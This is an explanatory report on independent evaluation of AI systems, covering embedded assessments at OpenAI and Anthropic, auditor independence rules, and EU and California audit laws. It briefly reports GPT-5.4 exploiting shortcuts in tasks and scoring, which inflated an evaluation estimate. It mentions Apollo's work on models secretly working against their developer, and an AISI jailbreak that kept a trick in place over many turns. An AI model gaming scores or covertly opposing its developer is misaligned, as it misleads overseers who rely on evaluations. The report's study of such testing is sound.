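Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the most serious of the summer's hacks.

The researchers consider the stated reasons a pretext. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he learned only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He points out in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that communicating with METR was part of his job. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access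 to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI said that all three safety researchers it fired had repeatedly broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations on outside assessment.

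Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. Either way, the episode matters to testers because evaluators rely on employees to explain records and point out what is missing, and employees who fear for their jobs will say less. Developers also have legitimate secrets to protect. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, agreed before the work starts, would help both evaluators and developers.

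### What the developers then allowed

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors, though the terms differ considerably.

| Assessor and developer | Subject | An important limit |
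|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what it learns from talking to staff |
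| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and it decides on requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

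Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, criticises the company's power to approve researchers and choose whom they interview in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The agreements are better than no access but fall well short of what Altman promised.

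METR's recent publications show how much a tester's right to publish can vary. For its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. In November, it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under an agreement separate from the embedded work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal that redactions had affected the rest. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details would have helped other companies speed up.

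METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So a tester that depends on a company for access can sometimes publish an unwelcome finding, though one example doesn't show how many such findings other testers have left out.

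### Gaps in the conflict-of-interest rules

Several evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, use a disclosure standard from the AI Evaluator Forum called AEF-1. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman examines the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). On the AEF-1 checklist, evaluators state whether their evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month, or who is negotiating for a job there, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman cites METR's study of Anthropic, during which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

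AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces many of the Forum's twelve members to a small circle of donors and former AI-company staff.

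Two more questions on the checklist would easily close the gap on recent and future jobs. Excluding everyone with a past connection would have much greater drawbacks. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. A sensible rule might require disclosure of past jobs and bar anyone negotiating a new one from working on the report.

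### What each remedy would fix

The proposed remedies deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The tester no longer depends on one client's fee | The developer may still control access | Somebody must run the fund and keep its contributors from controlling it |
| Random assignment | A vendor cannot shop for a lenient tester | A poor tester may get the job | Some testers will not know the industry |
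| Back-checks | Testers risk exposure if they miss or hide faults | Faults that both testers overlook | Repeated tests |
| Publication rights | A client cannot bury a bad result | A tester may still censor itself | Delays, and the risk of revealing attacks or trade secrets |
| Several testers | One firm's blind spot matters less | Testers may share methods, donors or hopes of future work | Each extra tester adds roughly a full fee |

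Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the most detailed proposal for a fund in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit, rather than the developers, would select and pay the assessors, and would rotate them after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron and earned millions in consulting fees from it before the company's accounting fraud came to light. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding.

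A fund would not have helped METR much, because METR already refuses payment and still needs developers to give it access. That access has to come from a law or a contract. California has begun to legislate on evaluators, but buyers of the support agent don't have to wait for a law, because they can refuse to buy it untested. An industry association could run a fund for ordinary vendors, keep a list of accredited testers for each industry, and pick a tester at random from the relevant list, so that the vendor has no say in the choice. The hospital's agent would then get a tester who knows medicine.

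Back-checks work best in combination with random assignment. Let *g* be what a tester gains by softening a report, *q* the chance that somebody repeats the test and *d* the chance that the repeat exposes the softening. The penalty deters the tester only if:

penalty > *g* ÷ (*q* × *d*)

In the earlier example, the tester gained £80,000 by keeping its client. If an organiser repeats one test in five, and a repeat exposes a softened report half the time, the tester has a one in ten chance of being caught. The penalty then has to exceed £800,000, or 20 years of fees, to deter it. Few small firms could pay that, although losing accreditation might cost them nearly as much. If the vendor cannot choose its next tester, the gain falls towards zero and a modest penalty is enough. Repeating one test in five would add an average of £8,000 to the price of a £40,000 test.

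Hiring several testers helps only if they search in different ways. If each of two teams has an independent 80 per cent chance of finding a serious weakness, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one will find it. If both run the same collection of attacks, the second may add almost nothing. The vendor must also be required to release both reports, or it will show buyers only the more favourable one.

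Transluce's terms suggest a compromise on publication that would suit the support agent. The tester would publish its method, the number of failures and a list of any requests the vendor refused. It would send the working attacks only to the vendor and a body that can act on them, such as the accreditation body. The vendor might get 60 days to fix a fault before publication, but could not use that time to change the verdict on the version that failed.

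## What do laws require of a test, and what does a certificate change?

An important buyer may persuade a vendor to publish its failures, but a law can require it to do so regardless of the buyer's bargaining power. So far, few laws require anyone to test an application like the support agent. More often, a law attaches some consequence to meeting a standard, and the value of a test report depends on that consequence.

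| Legal use of a standard | What it does for the vendor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of sale | Lets it sell the agent | A hospital may not buy an agent that has not passed |
| Presumption of compliance | Makes regulators start from the assumption that the agent meets the law | A regulator has to find a fault before it can order changes |
| Evidence in a lawsuit | Gives the court one more fact to weigh | A patient sues over a missed symptom, and the vendor shows the jury its test report |

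### The presumption in EU law

The EU's AI Act combines a condition of sale with a presumption. Before a company sells a "high-risk" system, it must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and sorting emergency patients. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but gives no figure, so it has the same weakness as the retailer's instruction to "be reasonable".

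A harmonised standard is meant to supply the detail. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write it. Once the Commission accepts the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard that covers only record-keeping would give the vendor no presumption about robustness. The vendor may use another method, but it then has to show that the method satisfies the Act. A regulator that finds the hospital's agent missing urgent symptoms can still act, whatever standard the vendor followed. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create the presumption, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

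The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committee missed that date. Its draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first to go out for public comment, in October 2025. That draft covers the procedures a company needs for designing, testing and monitoring its systems. A separate draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness and was further behind at the time. As with the ISO and NIST documents, experts found it easier to agree on how a company should manage its AI than on how the AI should behave. A European standard for high-risk systems was published in July 2026, but publication alone does not create a presumption of conformity, so a vendor should look for the citation in the Official Journal.

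The delay also pushed back the law's start dates. Most duties for high-risk AI were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Who needs an outside assessor in the EU

Even after those dates, many high-risk systems will reach the market without an outside test.

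| System | Who has to assess it |
|---|---|
| The retailer's refund agent, or a bank's agent that explains charges | Nobody, because neither use is high-risk |
| An agent that decides who gets a loan | The company that sells it |
| Software that picks people out of a crowd by their faces | An outside body, unless the company has applied harmonised standards in full and chooses to assess itself |
| An agent that advises patients on their symptoms, if it counts as a medical device | Usually an outside body, under medical-device law |

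A loan agent can therefore carry the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, based on first-party testing. For face recognition, a harmonised standard would reduce outside checking, because a company that follows it in full does not need an outside assessor. That may be reasonable if the standard is precise enough for a company to apply honestly to its own product, but not if it lets testers choose the questions.

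An outside body's certificate can last up to four years for the listed uses, compared with 12 months for AIUC-1. A substantial change requires a new assessment unless the company planned for it in the original one. If the developer replaces the model behind an agent, somebody has to decide whether that change is substantial, and the company selling the agent has an interest in deciding that it is not.

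### California's register of auditors

California has started by legislating on testers rather than products. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, neither of which requires a vendor to hire a tester. The law firm WilmerHale, writing on Mondaq (2026), counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification of AI, after Connecticut and Virginia.

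Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" from January 2029 must be registered with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checked how the vendor protects customers' records under the state's privacy law would have to register, but a firm that the retailer hired to trick the agent into overpaying refunds might not. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined the audit as a check on whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. Legislators replaced that wording, so the register will cover audits of controls more clearly than tests of behaviour.

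Registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

- They may not audit a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. A reasonable fee does not count as such a tie by itself.
- They may not audit anything that they materially designed, built or operated for the client.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while it continues.
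- Nobody may work on it who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The last two rules cover auditors' recent and future jobs, which Bak-Coleman found missing from the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. The final text omits that ban, so an auditor could sign a lenient report and ask the client for a job days later. The law also still lets clients choose and pay their own auditors.

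Each report must give the audit's scope and aims, the results and the documents behind them, and remedies for any faults where appropriate. It must also describe whether the client followed its own safety rules and include a signed statement that the audit complied with the law. The limitations section would be the most useful part for the bank, since the auditor must list there anything within the scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. This partly meets Bogen's proposal that assessors record what they left untested. But if the vendor keeps data leakage out of the scope, the auditor does not have to mention it. The auditor gives the report only to the client, and neither has to publish it, so the bank would need a contract that entitles it to a copy.

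Auditors must keep their records for ten years. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the violation. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reports by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

### Voluntary verification organisations

SB 813 adds an optional higher tier. The agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations if they demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. The California Senate describes the scheme as voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), applicants must describe the benchmarks, measures and methods they plan to use. They may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the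 fee cannot depend on the result. Each year they must report changes in their methods, governance and funding to the agency and the legislature.

The bank could learn more about a tester's skill from designation than from registration, but how much more depends on criteria that the agency has yet to write. The agency could give applicants a proficiency test with planted faults. The law does not require such a test, and criteria based on staff qualifications and written methods would be much easier to administer.

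To limit repeated work, SB 813 also requires the agency, where practicable, to let organisations reuse reports and audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements", provided that they satisfy the bill's requirements too. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 are possible sources of evidence, but reuse is not automatic and somebody must identify the gaps. The support agent's vendor might reuse its records of who approves refund limits, if they still fit the new use, and pay only for the missing work.

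The two laws gave the agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for verification organisations and until January 2029 to open the register. Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, moved the deadline for the criteria to 1 May 2027 and the deadline for the register almost certainly to 1 December 2027. The Mondaq summary gives both dates for the register, but Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the December date for the agency's work on it. Newsom also said in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* that he was moving oversight of auditors up "by a full year". The statutory ban on unregistered audits still begins in January 2029, so auditors should have about 13 months to register.

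### What California may make compulsory

The order also asked for advice on stronger laws by 16 November. The Government Operations Agency responded with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it wrote with the state's emergency office and outside experts. The agency recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommends a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency.

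Under California's proposal, licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the experts' brief in September had included the possibility that verification organisations would judge which standards were adequate for checking developers' safety documents. The new plan gives the public more say over the requirements, but two organisations could still turn "resists manipulation" into tests of very different difficulty unless the state compared their results.

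CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists two recommendations about testers' independence. The state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or skill. It would also consider assigning evaluations itself, so that developers no longer choose their testers. The trial in Gujarat supports assigning testers, but only as part of a wider package of changes.

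None of this is binding. Legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December, and Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. It is also unclear which companies in the supply chain the duties would cover. The governor's announcement refers to all AI developers, whereas UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. If only those major developers are covered, the support agent's vendor would get better evidence about the model it buys, but nobody would have to test the agent.

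A law can also require a weak test as easily as a strong one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that reliable evaluations are still notoriously difficult to build.

### Other duties to test

Illinois already requires major developers of advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year under SB 315, signed in July 2026, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). The audit is limited to checking whether the developer follows its own safety framework, according to *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Ya Libnan, 2026), which reprints an Axios article. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily, as could a vendor that writes a short list of risks for AIUC-1. A Massachusetts Senate bill would instead require independent evaluations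 of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic has backed that bill, while OpenAI has backed a narrower version.

California's SB 1119 applies to operators of companion chatbots, which people talk to for companionship. WilmerHale reports that operators must have independent child-safety audits, and that a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. The retailer's refund agent would presumably fall outside the law even if a teenager used it.

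Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. No court can enforce the accord, so a buyer should treat it as a statement of intent.

### How a compulsory audit worked in New York City

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and its experience is the best available evidence on how such a mandate works. Since July 2023, under Local Law 144, an employer may use certain software to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The auditor's main measure is:

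impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software recommends 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that published a ratio of 0.5 would have complied with that law, though it might well be breaking others.

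For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only where software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer can decide that it is exempt because its recruiters give the software's score less weight than an interview, and no outsider can check. The researchers therefore could not tell which employers were breaking the law and which were not covered by it. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

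The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

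A standard's scope should depend on facts an outsider can see. It is easy to check whether patients use an agent, but harder to check whether staff give its advice substantial weight. The standard could also require a company that considers itself exempt to file a short statement explaining why, so that outsiders can distinguish a company claiming an exemption from one that has simply failed to comply.

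The other lesson is that regulators need to check companies at random, as the engineers did with Gujarat's factories, rather than wait for complaints. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software scored her, so she has no reason to complain. A hospital patient may never learn that the agent should have passed her message to a nurse. Local Law 144's fines start at up to $500 and can accumulate daily, but even a large fine won't deter companies that have almost no chance of being caught. California's register may have the same problem. AB 1405 lets the agency investigate an auditor after somebody reports a violation, but few people outside the client will see the auditor's report. The auditor's employees are better placed to notice misconduct, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report it.

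### How much protection a certificate should give

Legislators changed their minds about how far SB 813 should protect companies in court. Suppose a patient sues the vendor because its agent told her that her chest pain could wait.

| Version of SB 813 | What the vendor gains |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | An affirmative defence: it can defeat the claim by proving that its agent held a certificate when the injury happened |
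| A later amendment | A rebuttable presumption: the court assumes that the vendor took reasonable care unless the patient proves otherwise |
| The law as enacted | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Pillsbury, a law firm, called the original defence "powerful". The final rule is much weaker. Its exact meaning is unclear, according to the Mondaq summary, though courts may treat an audit as a point in the defendant's favour. The rule covers the use of AI as well as its development, so the hospital could rely on an audit too. But it applies only to audits that follow a standard identified under SB 813, and the agency is still working on those standards.

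An audit can also help the patient's case. If the report listed missed symptoms as a fault and the vendor didn't fix it, her lawyer will want the jury to read the report. That gives a vendor a good reason to fix the faults a tester finds, but also a reason to ask for a narrow test.

Supporters of stronger legal protection can argue that it persuades vendors to test when they otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a vendor faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $5 million claim, an expected cost of $50,000. A certificate costs $30,000, and earning it would halve the risk. Without legal protection, the certificate saves the vendor only $25,000, so it isn't worth buying. If the certificate also removed 80 per cent of the remaining liability, the expected cost would fall to $5,000. The vendor would then save $45,000, so it would buy the certificate, and patients would be safer.

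The same protection can discourage a more careful vendor. Suppose this one already has a certificate and still faces an expected cost of $50,000. Another round of tests would cost $20,000 and halve the risk. More generally, extra testing pays for itself only if:

cost of testing < reduction in expected claims × (1 − share of liability removed)

With no protection, the vendor runs the extra tests because they save it $25,000. With 80 per cent protection they save only $5,000, so the vendor does only the minimum testing. Any protection above 20 per cent would have this effect in the example. Patients would suffer the same injuries as before but would bear more of the cost.

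Which effect is larger depends on how many vendors of each kind there are and how demanding the certificate is, and nobody has good figures for either. Current certificates often cover management or set no maximum failure rate, so strong protection would reward vendors for evidence with little bearing on the patient's injury. California's final rule is therefore the safer choice for now. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, takes a similar approach. Courts presume a product was defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury in question, but the seller gets no equivalent presumption for following a standard.

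If better tests later justify more protection, legislators could limit it to the version tested and the failures the test covered, and withdraw it when a vendor knew about a fault and did not fix it. They could also revive the two sets of standards in an earlier draft of SB 813, which a California Assembly committee analysis describes as one for minimum compliance and another for systems that substantially exceed it. A vendor that ran the extra tests could then show buyers a better certificate, and might recover the $20,000 through its prices even if the courts gave it no credit for those tests.

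## What can a third-party robustness provider credibly promise?

A certificate is worth paying for only if its wording matches the evidence behind it. A robustness provider is an outside firm that specialises in adversarial testing. After a month's work on the support agent, the provider can honestly tell the bank which attacks it tried, for how long and with what result, but not that the agent is safe.

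### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Evidence and access needed | Can a tester have them today? |
|---|---|---|
| The tests ran as described | A protocol written beforehand, complete logs and a fixed copy of the agent | Yes, though outsiders can rarely confirm which model the developer is serving |
| The tester found these failures and re-tested the fixes | Transcripts, repeated attempts and access to the repaired version | Yes, if the vendor allows time for a second round |
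| The failure rate on a defined population is below a stated limit | A random sample of that population and a measured grader error | Yes for a limit such as 1 in 1,000, but rarely for 1 in 10 million |
| Attackers with a stated budget did not succeed | Skilled teams that know the defences, and records of their time and attempts | Yes, for one version and one named goal |
| The agent is safe | Evidence about every serious hazard, future use and attacker, and agreement on how much risk is acceptable | No |

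A tester can follow its protocol exactly and still report a misleading figure. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes METR's test of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A tester that promises only that it ran the tests as described should therefore also say how it looked for such shortcuts.

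The second claim depends on the vendor's cooperation after the tester finds a failure. After finding a jailbreak in GPT-5.5, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could report the failure but could not confirm the fix. A repaired agent is also a new version, so the tester needs to repeat some ordinary cases as well as the attack. If the vendor stops a leak by making the agent stricter, the agent may also refuse honest customers.

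Neither the third claim nor the fourth implies the other, because customers do not search for weaknesses as thieves do. A bank worried about misquoted fees and stolen money needs both claims.

OpenAI recommends testing with the same kind of attackers that the claim covers. In the GPT-5.5 test, AISI's experts used a coding agent to build software that kept a successful trick in place over many turns and reused it on new requests. A tester who typed only single messages could have supported a narrower claim about simple prompting. OpenAI also warns that an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate a danger, which is a fair point, although OpenAI benefits when people accept it.

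Reporting the expected cost of a successful attack, as OpenAI suggests for repeated attempts, helps with both problems. If an attack on the bank's agent works once in 200 attempts and each attempt costs 5p, an attacker pays £10 on average to get a stranger's balance. A success rate of 0.5 per cent may sound reassuring to readers who don't also see how little the attack costs.

An attack test generates facts, but calling the agent safe also requires deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That decision combines the test results with other facts, such as how many customers the agent serves and how quickly staff would notice a leak. Buck, who writes about risk assessment at Redwood Research, separates generating facts from analysing evidence and doubts that one organisation should necessarily do both, because the skills may be very different.

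The closest claim to "safe" that an assessor could defend is about the vendor's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The assessor could say that the evidence supports the vendor's conclusion if certain assumptions hold. The bank could then check whether those assumptions hold for its own customers.

### How much the tester could see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time, which a phrase such as "full access" can blur together. With black-box access, a tester sends messages and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds limited views of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. White-box access opens the internals completely and lets the tester train the model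 further.

They combine these into three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, which might suit a model with significantly greater abilities.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, which might suit a decision to release a model that depends on the result.

More access can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, because the tester has more context and can investigate odd results. Time matters too. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to design new tests or repair broken ones.

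The support agent does not fit any single level of access. Its vendor rents the model from a developer and cannot see the model's internals, so it cannot show them to a tester. But it can hand over the system prompt, the code of every tool, the filter settings and last month's logs. Reading the look-up tool's code may be more useful than seeing inside the model for testing the rule on account balances. For a rule against investment advice, the tester has to rely mainly on the model's replies. A useful statement would therefore record the tester's access to each part of the agent.

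### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an outsider should place in an audit's conclusions. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust. The paper covers companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

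| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system, with filters on or off; selected documents and key staff | Most of what the company says | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, safety documents, incident records and interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
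| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break long-used encryption | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

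An AAL-1 auditor can find glaring faults, such as a safeguard that does not work, but would miss deliberate concealment. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examines is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not sophisticated fraud. An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment, and only AAL-4 is meant to satisfy someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can.

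Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. METR's access at Anthropic since October resembles AAL-2 in some ways, but an audit requires more than access.

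Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which test or certify AI and could gain from more auditing. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that his own institute does not aim to be the auditor, although it plans pilot audits. Brundage and colleagues call the scale's levels preliminary sketches. The scale's main benefit is that readers can see at once what an auditor has assumed, which is useful however much auditing they want.

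AL1 and AAL-1 are easy to confuse, but AL1 describes access and AAL-1 describes confidence. An AAL-1 auditor would also see the model's raw scores for possible next words, which are not part of black-box access as Charnock and colleagues define it.

### What carries over to a vendor

The support agent's vendor cannot simply claim an AAL. Brundage and colleagues' definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that only deploy other developers' models without significantly extending what those models can do. Adding tools can count as an extension, so some vendors of powerful agents may qualify, but a refund tool with a £100 limit is too minor an extension to make its vendor a frontier developer.

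The price would not suit the vendor either. A test of 50 to 100 hours, like many in the Singapore pilot, would cost £7,500 to £15,000 at an assumed £150 an hour, a small fraction of the price of the cheapest AAL-1 audit. For that money, a tester can examine a few rules carefully but not investigate a whole company.

Stating what the tester took on trust would require almost no effort. The vendor might, by mistake or on purpose, give the tester a copy of the agent with stricter filters than the bank's live version. To check, the tester could compare digital fingerprints of the prompt, tool code and filter settings in both copies. The bank could also run 200 of the tester's messages through its live agent and compare the actions. These checks would catch most mistakes and crude tricks, but a vendor determined to cheat could still switch the filters back afterwards.

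Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which a true finding about one part creates a false impression of the whole. A vendor with thirty versions of the agent might submit the best-behaved one. Or the agent might refuse every request for a balance while the vendor keeps transcripts of customers' chats on an unprotected server. To avoid these errors, the tester can name the version it tested and state that it did not test how the vendor stores data.

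They argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. This condition is reasonable for rules that depend on the model's judgement, such as recognising a request for investment advice. It matters less for the £100 refund limit, because the tool enforces it.

### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

In the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outside assessors can serve three functions. Each would support a different claim about the support agent.

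In confirmation, the assessor checks the company's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or examining how it reasons from results to conclusions. If the vendor reports 3 overpayments in 200 refund conversations, a tester could repeat all 200. A matching result would show that the vendor reported its test fairly, but not that it had asked the right questions. Reviewing the methods might reveal missing questions, but not mistakes made while running the test. The Forum suggests focusing on surprising results and those close to a threshold.

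In a robustness assessment, the assessor chooses its own methods, which may include attacks. Such an assessment can support the claims about failures, failure rates and attackers. Its weakness, as the Forum acknowledges, is that it depends on the testers' skill.

In supplementation, an outsider adds expertise or staff to the company's own testing. A doctor who helps the vendor write better symptom tests may do more for the hospital's patients than a formal audit would, but she has not independently checked the agent. The vendor would mislead the hospital if it advertised her work as an "independent assessment".

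The Forum and Brundage and colleagues disagree most about who controls the assessment. The Forum describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths the developers find useful, and giving them only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen their inquiry, and to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. A bank should prefer the second approach, even though companies have secrets to protect, because the first lets the vendor keep the tester away from the part most likely to fail.

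### What to disclose and what to withhold

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* says evaluators should at least state the purpose of the test, the method, the version and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. It also says almost every report should give a margin of error.

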